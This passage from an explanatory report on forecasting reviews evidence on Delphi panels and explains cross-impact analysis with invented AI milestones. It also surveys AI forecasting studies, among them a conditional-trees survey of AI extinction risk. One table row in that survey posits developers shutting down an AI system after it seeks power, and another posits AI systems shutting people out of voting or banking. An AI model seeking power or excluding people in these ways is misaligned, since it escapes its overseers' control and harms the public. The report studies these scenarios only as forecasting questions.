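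Sackman's proposed remedy, that organisations replace Delphi with rigorous questionnaires designed by social scientists, was also only partial. Better questionnaires would help with wording and the choice of respondents, but nobody in 1975 could use them to find out whether a forecast for 2010 was right. Sackman held that forecasts are suspect until someone can check them against independent facts.

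Goldschmidt (1975) defended Delphi in *Scientific Inquiry or Political Critique?*, accepting that many studies had been poor but arguing that Sackman was wrong to blame the method for how people had used it. *In Defense of Delphi* (Coates, 1975) described the method as a last resort for problems with no adequate model, useful for showing participants how complicated an issue is rather than for producing reliable data.

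O'Brien's review of Delphi's development describes two more responses to Sackman's critique. Helmer rejected it completely, but admitted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and called for much more research on collecting judgments. Twiss thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be entirely dismissed, because RAND had published them. Publication by RAND is a reason to read the critique, but little evidence that it was right.

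Goldschmidt's reply is fair where a study was careless, but it doesn't answer the problem of overconvergence, which appeared in experiments that Delphi's own developers designed. Coates may offer the strongest defence of Delphi as a way to explore a problem, but gives up the claim that it forecasts accurately, which matters most to anyone who wants to know when machine intelligence will arrive.

### The score in controlled comparisons

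Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups did better than the pooled answers of people who had not interacted in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured methods.

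The first of these tallies is the more important, because pooling answers without interaction is what a one-round survey does. Twelve to two sounds decisive, but Rowe and Wright's later breakdown makes it less so:

| Result for Delphi against pooled individual answers | Studies |
|---|---|
| Significant gain in accuracy over the rounds | 5 |
| Better more often than not, or by an insignificant margin | 5 |
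| Better only under some conditions | 2 |
| No substantial difference | 2 |
| Worse | 2 |

Two of the five significant gains may come from the same data. In one of the studies with mixed results, Jolson and Rossow used panels of computing company staff and naval personnel. The panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own fields, and less accurate on other subjects.

Counting studies also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one. Many of the experiments used students and gave them only averages as feedback, whereas a Delphi study is supposed to use experts and pass on their reasons. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, reports that validation studies were few and often didn't describe the relevant conditions. The evidence suggests that feedback helps more often than it hurts, but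 doesn't show that it helps much or that it helps with forecasts decades ahead.

Graefe and Armstrong (2011) later found a similar result in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task*. They gave groups ten factual questions, again with known answers, which were all percentages. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates, though the four methods did not differ significantly overall.

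### Reasons and facts

If the median mostly creates pressure to conform, organisers could leave it out and send only the panellists' reasons. Rowe and Wright (1996) compared three kinds of second round, in which people saw averages without reasons, reasons without averages, or no feedback at all. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to move towards the truth, and they improved more than either of the other groups. People who saw averages made larger changes, which did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

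Dalkey had found no such benefit in 1968. He asked students with outlying answers for their reasons and showed the reasons to the group, which did no better than a group that saw only the statistics. The students were guessing at almanac figures, so their reasons were mostly further guesses. Dalkey suggested that "piling opinion on opinion" might bring quickly diminishing returns, but that hard information might be different.

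Dalkey and colleagues found that adding a relevant fact to the usual feedback made groups significantly more accurate. In an experiment of this kind, Dalkey and Brown report that groups given a fact went from being wrong by a factor of about 3.6 to a factor of about 2.2. The comparison groups, which heard only what the rest of the group thought, went from 3.3 to 3.1.

This suggests that feedback is most valuable when a panellist knows something the others don't and can explain it. In the Japanese survey that missed Dolly the sheep, for example, a sentence about the cloning work might have persuaded the whole panel. Rowe and Wright recommend collecting reasons from everyone, including people near the median, because two panellists may give the same date for different reasons.

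Further rounds are less useful once people have shared what they know. In one of Dalkey's experiments, the answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth. Brockhoff found that accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, while another team found gains up to the fourth. Organisers who continue until the panel agrees may therefore end with a less accurate answer than the panel gave in an earlier round.

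### Scoring forecasts after the event

Laboratory experiments cannot last thirty years, so the remaining test is to go back to old forecasts. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) revisited a Delphi forecast from 1969 and asked the original contributors to assess their predictions. The forecasts looked over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This is evidence against the 1969 study, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether feedback made the forecasts more or less accurate.

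Researchers have also scored much larger collections, including the well-known list of 100 technical innovations in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) uses ratings from a panel of eight experts assembled by Richard Albright. Each judge rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, the threshold for counting as accurate. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best rated, and human hibernation was among the worst.

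Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which might mean they expected that share to come true. Their shorter list of "less likely" innovations supports this reading. They described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities of up to 83%, so the items on the main list should have been even more likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He also considers a weaker reading, in which they gave most items perhaps a 65–90% chance, and even then they were too confident.

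The score depends partly on the judges, who differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes, but not about the much vaguer "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to forecast the same list, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries.

Comparisons across methods are also hard to interpret because forecasters choose their methods to suit their questions. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, found that quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were best at predicting when something would happen, while methods that collected expert opinion were best at predicting things that eventually happened. But forecasters extrapolate trends for things that are already measured,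 such as the speed of computers, and turn to experts when there is no trend to extend. The experts' dates may have been less accurate because their questions were harder.

Kott and Perconti (2018) reported more encouraging results in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They scored predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged their accuracy quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, much as RAND's panel had done better on office records than on robots. But their assessors also had to decide what each forecast meant, and the forecasts came from individual authors' writings, not from Delphi panels.

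Very little of this scoring concerns Delphi. None of the 100 forecasts in *The Year 2000* came from a Delphi study, and Fye and colleagues' expert category covers several ways of collecting opinion. The large exception is the Japanese programme, whose evaluators judged thousands of Delphi topics but did not check the dates. To find out whether feedback improved accuracy, evaluators would need to score first-round and last-round medians from the same people on identically worded milestones. NISTEP's surveys nearly meet these conditions, since they put the same topics to largely the same respondents twice. Recent AI tournaments that record forecasts before and after deliberation will allow a similar test once their questions resolve.

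## How cross-impact analysis works

A Delphi panel estimates a date for each milestone separately, even when reaching one would make another much more likely. Suppose a panel gives each of two milestones a 50% chance by 2040. If the milestones are independent, the chance of reaching both by then is 25%. If one would lead directly to the other, the chance could be close to 50%, and if they are rival ways of doing the same job, it could be close to zero. The panel's median dates would be the same in all three cases.

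Forecast events can affect one another. Most members of RAND's automation panel, for example, thought automatic translation would make a universal language unnecessary. Cross-impact analysis asks experts how much each event in a set would change the chances of the others, then recalculates all the probabilities together.

### From a card game to a computer program

*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) traces the technique to Future, a game that Gordon and Helmer designed in 1966 for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card described a possible event and stated its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to read how it changed the probabilities of other events. For example, the event might raise the probability of event 12 by 10% and lower that of event 53 by 15%. The card also gave a brief reason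 for each change.

(As Gordon describes the rule, an event happened if the die showed a number at least as high as its probability. That would make likely events rarer, so he presumably meant the reverse.)

By the end, the players had one stack of events that had happened and another of events that had not. They could also "invest" in an event, as a company invests in research. Sometimes the best way to bring about an event was to invest in a different one that made it more likely.

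Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program at the University of California, Los Angeles, and published it in *Initial Experiments with the Cross-Impact Matrix Method of Forecasting* (1968). The procedure goes as follows:

1. The organisers choose a set of events and a final year, and experts estimate each event's initial probability of happening by then.
2. The experts fill in a cross-impact matrix, a table whose cells state how the occurrence of the row event changes the chance of the column event. They judge the direction of the effect, its strength, and how long it takes to be felt.
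3. The computer picks an event at random.
4. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the number is below its current probability.
5. If the event happens, the computer adjusts the probabilities of the events it has not yet decided.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has decided every event, which completes one run.

The computer repeats this many times, starting from the initial probabilities each time. An event's new probability is the share of runs in which it happens. This use of repeated random draws is called the Monte Carlo method.

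### The update rule

Gordon and Hayward needed a rule that would never push a probability below 0 or above 1. They used a quadratic curve that leaves an impossible event impossible and a certain event certain. It is equivalent to

P′ = P + *kS*((*t* − *t*ₘ)/*t*)P(1 − P)

Here P is the affected event's probability before the update and P′ is its probability afterwards. The direction *k* is +1 if the event that happened makes the affected event more likely and −1 if less likely. The strength *S* ranges from 0 to 1, *t* is the number of years to the final date, and *t*ₘ is the year the first event happened. The fraction gives earlier events more weight because they leave more time for the effect to work.

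Suppose an event has a probability of 0.4 over a 20-year period, and another event in year 5 favours it with a strength of 0.8. The time fraction is 15/20, or 0.75, so the new probability is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.544. If the second event had happened in year 15, the probability would have risen only to 0.448. An equally strong opposing event in year 5 would have lowered it to 0.256.

The curve is convenient, but it limits how much one event can change the probability of another. Even at full strength and with no delay, an event can raise another's probability from P only to 1 − (1 − P)², as if the second event had been given another independent chance to occur. A probability of 0.1 can rise no higher than 0.19. This is a problem for forecasting technology, where one invention may be almost the only thing another still requires. The probability also cannot fall below P², so the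 rule cannot represent an event that makes another impossible.

Later programs usually work with odds instead, which avoids this limit. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In one of Gordon's examples, the experts judge that event 2 would raise the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.60. The odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, so whenever event 2 happens, the program multiplies the odds of event 1 by 4.5. When event 2 doesn't happen, the program uses a separate multiplier, which is usually below 1 in such a case.

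### Three invented milestones

The following matrix is invented, including every number in it. Its three events are:

- **A:** an AI system completes a month-long research project without help.
- **B:** a household robot does most chores in a home it has never seen.
- **C:** a major government requires a licence to train the most powerful AI models.

Each cell combines direction, strength and timing into one number, which multiplies P(1 − P) in the update rule.

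| If this happens | Initial probability | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research system | 0.5 | – | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| B: household robot | 0.4 | 0 | – | +0.2 |
| C: licences | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | – |

In one run, the computer might pick A first and draw 0.31. That is below 0.5, so A happens, which raises the probability of B to 0.544 and of C to 0.384. It then picks C and draws 0.72, so no government introduces licences and the probability of B stays at 0.544. Finally, it draws 0.50 for B, which is below 0.544, so the robot arrives. At its initial probability of 0.4, B would not have happened on the same draw.

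With only three events, one can calculate the average over all possible runs exactly. The probability of A falls from 50% to 48%, B rises from 40% to 42%, and C rises from 30% to 33%. These changes are small, given that some effects in the matrix are fairly strong. A thousand runs would barely detect the change in B, because random variation alone would typically move the result by about 1.5 percentage points.

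The changes are small partly because the research system (A) arrives in only about half the runs. The random order also weakens the effects. In half the runs, the computer decides the outcome for the robot (B) first, so A cannot make B more likely.

The same thing seems to happen in Gordon's illustration about the chemical industry. The experts judged that a shift of chemical research onto computers would cut the chance of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 5%. When Gordon sets the shift to certain and reruns the matrix, the chance comes out at 13%. In a second test, he sets increased government intervention to certain. The experts judged that this would raise the chance of declining returns from 20% to 40%, but the program gives 29%.

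Both results are about halfway between the initial figure and the experts' answer, as one would expect if the program decided the affected event too early in half its runs. For someone who wants to know what follows once chemical research has moved onto computers, the 5% in the matrix is the better figure, though the program's results could be defended because even a certain event may come too late to influence another.

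### Judgments that contradict each other

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B|A) for the probability of B given A. If the matrix contains conditional probabilities, the experts cannot fill it in freely, because their initial estimates already limit the answers. The probability of B has to be an average over the futures with A and the futures without it:

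P(B) = P(A)P(B|A) + P(not A)P(B|not A)

Suppose an expert gives the research system a 50% chance and the robot a 40% chance, as in the invented matrix. Out of 100 possible futures, 50 contain the research system and 40 contain the robot. Even if every future with the robot also has the research system, the robot appears in only 40 of those 50, so P(B|A) cannot exceed 0.8. An expert who answers 0.9 has given three estimates that cannot all be right.

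If the expert puts P(B|A) at 0.7, the robot (B) arrives in 35 of the 50 futures with the research system (A). The robot arrives in 40 futures in total, so the other five must be among the 50 without the research system, which makes P(B|not A) 0.1. The expert's answer also fixes P(A|B) at 0.875, because 35 of the 40 futures with the robot contain the research system.

The general limits are

(P(A) + P(B) − 1)/P(A) ≤ P(B|A) ≤ P(B)/P(A)

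with 0 and 1 as the outer limits where these go beyond them. Gordon regards the check as one of the main benefits of the exercise. When an answer is out of bounds, the experts must decide whether they got the conditional probability wrong or had never properly allowed for the other event in their initial estimate, and either way they learn something.

However, a matrix can pass this check and still be impossible. For example, three events might each have a probability of 0.5, and an expert might say that no two of them can happen together. Every pair is within its limits, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1, and these add up to 1.5. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out the conditions a set of probabilities must satisfy to be admissible and expressed misgivings about the practice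 of the time. They also gave bounds on the probability that several events all happen or all fail to happen, and suggested that these bounds could replace the Monte Carlo runs.

The chemical-industry matrix breaks another rule. The chance that two events both happen must be the same whichever one you start from, so P(A)P(B|A) must equal P(B)P(A|B). Gordon's experts gave the shift to computers a 25% chance, and declining returns a 5% chance if the shift happens, so the chance of both is 1.25%. But they also gave declining returns a 20% chance, and the shift a 50% chance if returns decline, so the chance of both is 10%.

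The experts presumably reasoned that if conventional research stops being profitable, companies will try computers, and their returns will then recover. This is a sensible account of causes, but the two conditional probabilities contradict each other, because if one event is evidence for another, the second must also be evidence for the first.

The objection therefore depends on whether the cells describe evidence or causes. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is more likely, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Experts who are asked for the "new probability" of B "if A occurs" can reasonably estimate what A would cause, and such effects need not be symmetrical. The invented matrix, in which A makes B more likely but B has no effect on A, is defensible only if the cells describe causes. In that case, the organisers cannot use the rules of conditional probability to check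 them and need some other reason to believe the results.

### Counting an influence twice

An expert who gives the household robot a 40% chance has probably already considered how likely AI research systems are and how much they would help. If the program then raises that estimate whenever such a system appears, it counts the same influence twice.

The expert above reached 40% by averaging 70% with the research system and 10% without it. Suppose a program first determines whether A happens, then raises B to 70% if it does and, like the original game, leaves B at 40% if it does not. The program will report a 55% chance of the robot, the average of 70% and 40%, even though the expert's opinions have not changed.

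One of the two ways Gordon describes of avoiding this is for the organisers to ask for each initial probability on the assumption that none of the other events has happened. The expert should then answer 10%, which leaves the effects of the other events for the program to add. This works for two events, but with thirty the expert has to imagine a world in which nothing else on the list ever happens, which may be harder to judge than the world they expect.

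Alternatively, the organisers can accept estimates that already allow for the other events and have the program lower B's probability whenever A does not occur. The average for this pair is then 40% again. Gordon calls this approach more elegant and says that forecasters use it often. But it gives up much of the original purpose, because if the final probabilities match the initial ones, the analysis has not improved the forecast. Its value then lies in exposing contradictions and showing what would change if some event became certain.

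Delphi organisers do not normally tell panellists to ignore the other events on the list, so the panel's estimates presumably already allow for them. A program that takes these estimates into the matrix and treats them as if each event stood alone will count the events' effects on each other twice.

Double counting can also occur between the causes. Suppose two events would each raise the robot's chance from 40% to 70%, both because they would show that computing had become very cheap. If both happen, a program that multiplies the odds by the same factor for each event gives 89%. But the expert may think the second event adds nothing, because the first already showed that computing was cheap.

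### Too many questions, and still not enough

With *n* events, the experts must make *n*(*n* − 1) judgments about pairs, since each event can affect every other. Gordon says that most studies include between 10 and 40 events, which means between 90 and 1,560 judgments. He warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." A panel of 20 people judging 40 events would have to give 31,200 answers, and a Delphi study would then send these back to the panel for another round.

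Organisers can keep the list of events short, but the program cannot account for events they leave out. A matrix drawn up in 1992 that included the international ISDN network but not the internet could not have shown the internet making ISDN unnecessary.

Even a complete set of pairwise estimates leaves out the effects of events in combination. For example, an expert might give an automated chemistry laboratory an 80% chance if both the research system and the robot exist, and 5% otherwise. If asked for the laboratory's chance given only that the research system exists, the expert has to average over whether the robot exists too, and answers 57.5%. In a run with the research system but no robot, a program that multiplies odds will combine this answer with the one for a missing robot and give the laboratory about a 14% chance, instead of the expert's 5%.

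Asking about combinations directly would solve this, but it would require many more questions. With ten events, there are 90 questions about how one event affects another, and a further 360 about how a pair of events affects a third. Gordon recognised that important effects may involve three or more events, but thought that including them would make collecting the judgments vastly more complex.

### Four attempts at repair

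Dalkey's *An Elementary Cross-Impact Model* (1972), which Linstone and Turoff reprinted in their handbook, treats the cells strictly as conditional probabilities. The organisers must therefore resolve any inconsistencies in the experts' answers before calculating scenarios. In the chemical industry example, they would have to choose one figure for the chance that both events happen, whether 1.25%, 10% or something in between.

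This gives the results a clear meaning. Once the probabilities are consistent, analysts also don't need to decide events in a random order. However, the matrix no longer distinguishes causes from symptoms. A ministry can use it to learn that B is likely in futures where A happens, but not whether funding A would bring about B.

Murray Turoff's *An Alternative Approach to Cross-Impact Analysis* (1972) starts from the opposite assumption, that the expert's overall view is sound and the analyst must find the causal links that would explain it. *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (1979), a thesis by US Navy lieutenant Schindler that compares the main versions of the method, calls this "assumed consistency".

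Turoff's model uses the logarithm of the odds. For two events, it can be written as

ln[P(B)/(1 − P(B))] = *G* + *C* × P(A)

where *C* is the strength of the link from A to B, and *G* stands for everything outside the model. With more events, each has its own *C*. The expert first gives an initial probability for every event, and then says how B would change if A were certain. With A at 50% and B rising from 40% to 70%, *C* is about 2.5. The user can then change A's probability and see how B responds. If A becomes impossible, B falls to 16%.

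The model is fitted to the expert's existing view, so its probabilities change only when the user alters something. This avoids double counting. The model also uses no random draws. But its answers only approximately obey the laws of probability. For example, the expert's figures imply that B has a 10% probability when A is impossible, but the model gives 16%. Turoff continued to develop the approach for decades. In *Major Extension to Cross-Impact Analysis*, Turoff and Banuls (2011) added separate types of event for initial conditions and outcomes, so that one model could cover different starting points and goals.

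SMIC, a French method from 1974, adjusts experts' contradictory probability estimates as little as possible to make them consistent. Schindler correctly credits it to Duperrin and Michel Godet, while Gordon's history names Duperrin and Gabus. The experts estimate each event's initial probability, its probability if each other event happens, and its probability if each other event does not. The program then considers every possible combination of events. With six events there are 64, from none happening to all six. It assigns a probability to each combination so that the total is 100% and the implied estimates are as close as possible, by least squares, to the experts' own.

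SMIC produces a ranked list of complete futures with coherent probabilities, which is closer to what a planner wants than a list of separate figures. However, it needs nearly twice as many answers, and they don't determine the ranking. For six events, consistent judgments about single events and pairs fix only 21 independent quantities, while the 64 combinations have 63 free probabilities. Many rankings may therefore fit the experts' views equally well, and the program has to select one using a criterion the experts didn't supply. The number of combinations also doubles with each added event and passes a million at 20 events.

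The German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle dropped probabilities in his cross-impact balances method, published in 2006. As the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains, analysts list the important variables, or "descriptors", and the states each can take. They then score how far each state promotes or inhibits every state of the other variables, usually from −3 to +3. A combination of states is consistent if no variable has another state that the rest of the combination favours more.

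This example reuses the three invented milestones, each with the states "yes" and "no". The research system adds 2 points to the case for the robot and 2 to the case for licences. Licences take 1 point from the case for the robot, and the robot adds 1 to the case for licences. If a milestone is absent, its effects are reversed. In the first version, neither licences nor the robot affects the research system. Only two of the eight combinations are then consistent, one in which all three milestones happen and one in which none does. A future with the research system but no licences is inconsistent because the scores favour licences.

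If licences hold back the research system and their absence helps it, no consistent combination remains. The research system leads to licences, licences stop the research system, its absence removes the case for licences, and without licences the system returns. This cycle might describe a lasting political struggle, but it makes less sense for milestones that can happen only once, since nobody can undo the first successful research project. The method is therefore better suited to questions about which conditions could persist together than to questions about when a breakthrough will arrive.

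Weimer-Jehle's method avoids asking experts for probabilities they may not be able to judge, and it can handle variables with several states. But it may need more scores than the original, because each pair of variables has a score for every pair of states. It also does not show whether a consistent future has a 60% or a 1% chance. Many scenario planners would not mind. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) reports that the first generation at Shell and elsewhere was adamant that scenarios should never have probabilities, and that very few scenario analysts have ever used cross-impact analysis.

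### Whether it makes forecasts more accurate

The method rests on the assumption that experts can judge conditional probabilities better than unconditional ones, or at least that the two together are more accurate. Nearly thirty years after the game, Gordon still called the first assumption "unproved" and wanted research on whether the smaller, conditional judgments are easier to make or more accurate.

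None of the four repairs seems to have a published record that scores both its forecasts and the experts' unadjusted estimates against actual events. Most tests have measured other things. Schindler tried cross-event analysis on an imaginary crisis in South Asia, which could show whether officials would find it helpful but not whether its probabilities were right. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation* revised the same kind of probabilities by Monte Carlo and by Turoff's approach to see how revision affected the ranking of events by expected impact, but agreement between the two methods would not mean that either was accurate.

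Real applications could have provided better evidence. Gordon mentions a 1974 study for the Paris Airport Authority of events that might affect air traffic up to 1990. By the time he wrote, anyone could have checked which of those events had happened, but he cites the study only as an application. The CIA also used the method to analyse the future of Rhodesia, which became Zimbabwe in 1980. A single political outcome would be weak evidence about calibration, but a large collection of such studies might be more useful.

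A proper test would record the experts' direct estimates, apply the cross-impact calculation, and later compare both sets with what happened. If the adjustment is small, this would take a very large number of forecasts. For example, if the true probability for the robot is the adjusted 42% rather than the original 40%, it would take nearly 10,000 independent events of this kind to distinguish the two reliably using the usual squared-error score.

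Conditional estimates often differ from direct ones by 20 or 30 points, which should make them easier to test. But if an expert estimates what will happen once a research system exists, nobody can score that estimate unless the system is built.

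## Cross-impact and conditional forecasts applied to AI

Few researchers seem to have used cross-impact analysis to forecast AI, and they have mostly produced scenarios rather than dates. Since 2019, forecasters have more often used related methods that need fewer conditional judgments, such as estimating how much various events would change the probability of a single outcome.

### Cross-impact studies of AI

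The Delphi studies of AI products and automatic factories in the early 1970s forecast a date for each item separately. Gordon's chemical-industry matrix is closer to a cross-impact forecast of AI, because one of its events is a shift of research onto computers, but he used it only to illustrate the method. Early users of cross-impact balances, which use scores instead of probabilities, worked mainly on subjects other than AI. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) lists projects on energy, innovation systems, carbon emissions and sustainability.

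The clearest application to AI is a 2023 study by Kilian and colleagues. According to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), their scenarios fell into four clusters:

- AI advances slowly while countries isolate themselves from each other.
- AI advances at a moderate pace, and power passes from nation states to the leading AI companies.
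- AI advances at a moderate pace, and many systems of limited ability spread through the economy.
- AI advances quickly under central control, starting in a non-Western country.

Each cluster implies different risks, so a government could check whether a policy would work in all four. But the clusters do not give a date for any milestone.

Mohebbi and Torfi, in *Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development*, applied similar tools to Iran. They first used MICMAC, which ranks variables by their direct and indirect influence on each other, to find what drives the country's AI development. They then used ScenarioWizard, a program for cross-impact balances, to find combinations of conditions that are consistent with each other. The output was again a set of scenarios for policymakers.

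*Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* combines similar steps with judgments from a larger group, because critics complain that the method is slow and relies on too few experts. Its developers have also worked on scenarios for AI adoption in higher education.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses a single language model to simulate a panel of experts on energy and climate, so AI supplies the judgments and is not the subject of the forecast. This saves time, but the simulated experts probably share the model's errors.

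Cross-impact analysis is rarely used in mainstream AI forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) does not include it in its list of methods. The paper concentrates on expert surveys, prediction markets, trend extrapolation and models based on computing power, and also discusses scenario planning, simulations and science fiction.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* encourages AGI companies to try cross-impact analysis before important decisions, such as releasing a new model, although it found no empirical studies of the method's accuracy. It also warns that the usual simulations concentrate on likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance will not appear in more than a third of simulations with a thousand runs.

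### Maps instead of matrices

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) proposed using scenario maps to study routes to human-level AI. These maps have arrows from each development to the ones it might lead to. Ross Gruetzemacher made them part of a broader framework for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) describes the framework as integrating several forecasting techniques. Gruetzemacher wanted to distil many forecasts into one map with probabilities for different dates, but in 2019 this was only a proposal.

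The Modelling Transformative AI Risks project published a related map in 2022. It covers the debate about catastrophic risks from AI, so many of its nodes are disputed claims rather than dated events. One example is the claim that AI progress will be sudden. Arrows show which claims bear on which others. The project also built software that can calculate the implications of probability estimates for the claims.

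Unlike a cross-impact matrix, a map includes only the links that its makers consider important. With 30 events and two arrows leading to each, experts have 60 links to judge instead of 870. However, when the makers leave out an arrow, they assume that one event has no direct effect on another, and the experts may never get to question that assumption.

### How conditional trees work

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses a method called conditional trees to identify which events would be most informative about a distant outcome. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The trial's "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the human population falling below 5,000.

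The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and extinction risks and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. A typical interview had four steps:

1. The interviewee estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100.
2. They suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date, often 2030, and would raise that estimate considerably.
3. They chose the best suggestion, described it in more detail, and estimated the chance of extinction if it happened.
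4. They repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070.

FRI's staff turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, most with detailed resolution criteria. For example, one interviewee worried that AI could leave many people without control over their own lives. The resulting question listed several ways this could happen, such as AI systems preventing 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

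Eight superforecasters then gave judgments, spending about a minute on each question. FRI used these and other ratings to choose 13 questions for its main survey, including two from an existing forecasting website. It asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts also took part, but each answered only some of the questions, so each question received just four to six expert answers.

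This survey covers one column of a cross-impact matrix. The forecasters judged how each event would affect the chance of extinction, but not how the events would affect each other. For 13 events, that takes 13 conditional judgments, while a full matrix including extinction would need 182. FRI also accepted events that were evidence about extinction but not causes of it, so a highly rated event may not be something a government should try to prevent.

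In a separate survey, seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four events. They thought extinction would be about 11 times as likely if all four happened, and about a third as likely if none did. These answers cover the combined effects of several events, which a matrix of pairs leaves out.

### Calculating the value of an answer

FRI ranked the questions by their value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. The uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is its entropy:

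H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when the probability is 50%, and 0 when the outcome is certain. If U is the ultimate question and C is the earlier event, the value of information is

H(P(U)) − P(C)H(P(U|C)) − P(not C)H(P(U|not C))

The invented expert gave a household robot a 40% chance overall, 70% with an AI research system and 10% without it, and gave the system itself an even chance of existing. The expert's uncertainty about the robot is 0.971 bits. It would fall to 0.881 if the expert learned that the system exists and to 0.469 if the expert learned that it does not, an average of 0.675. The value of learning whether the system exists is therefore 0.296 bits, about 30% of the original uncertainty.

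Now suppose that a new kind of robot hand would raise the robot's chance from 40% to 95%, but has only a 1% chance of being invented. The value of learning whether it exists is about 0.010, or 1% of the original uncertainty. The value is small because the expert will probably never receive news of the hand, even though that news would change the forecast more than news of the research system would.

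FRI reports the value as a percentage of the forecaster's original uncertainty. Otherwise, every question would get a tiny score for a forecaster who was already nearly sure that AI would not cause extinction.

### Which AI events were most informative

The table gives average answers for the leading questions. "Value" is the expected share of uncertainty about extinction that learning the answer would remove.

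| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters: chance | Value | Experts: chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6% | 6.3% | Not asked | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel or other basic activities | 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 37% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.7% | 17% | 0.6% |
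| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 54% | 3.0% |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens possible and soon affordable | 2030 | 39% | 1.4% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Heavy AI investment, with alignment very difficult and too little political attention to safety | 2070 | 38% | 0.5% | 19% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 34% | 0.4% | 46% | 14.7% |
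| Machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 53% | 0.1% | 60% | 4.2% |

The superforecasters' two highest-rated events involve visible harm. The experts gave more weight to alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. But these panels were too small to establish a ranking, and no difference in value between individual questions was statistically significant.

One person's answer could change the result considerably. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table only a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which made the value 25% for that person. Without that answer, the superforecasters' average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%.

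The experts' highest-rated question is also ambiguous. It would resolve positively either if AGI existed but was not aligned or if nobody had built AGI. On average, the experts thought a positive answer would make extinction more likely, while the superforecasters thought it would make extinction less likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken a positive answer as a sign that AGI had not arrived.

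The last row is the most interesting for AI timelines. The two groups gave similar chances of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, although only four experts answered. Yet the experts' average estimate of extinction risk was about 17%, against 0.25% for the superforecasters. Their disagreement about extinction therefore seems to have had little to do with when machines would match human intelligence.

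FRI also compared its questions with popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the superforecasters rated FRI's as nine times more informative on average. This supports using interviews to find relevant events, but the comparison favored FRI because the websites had not chosen their questions to be informative about extinction.

The estimates may also have been unstable. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.25% to 0.94% between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey of combinations the following spring, because two of them changed their minds. That is a larger proportional rise than they had expected most of the events in the table to cause.

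Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a forecasting website, lets anyone forecast extinction, four of the most informative events, and extinction conditional on each event. The series could attract many more forecasters, though not necessarily more expert ones.

### Looking for events that would settle a disagreement

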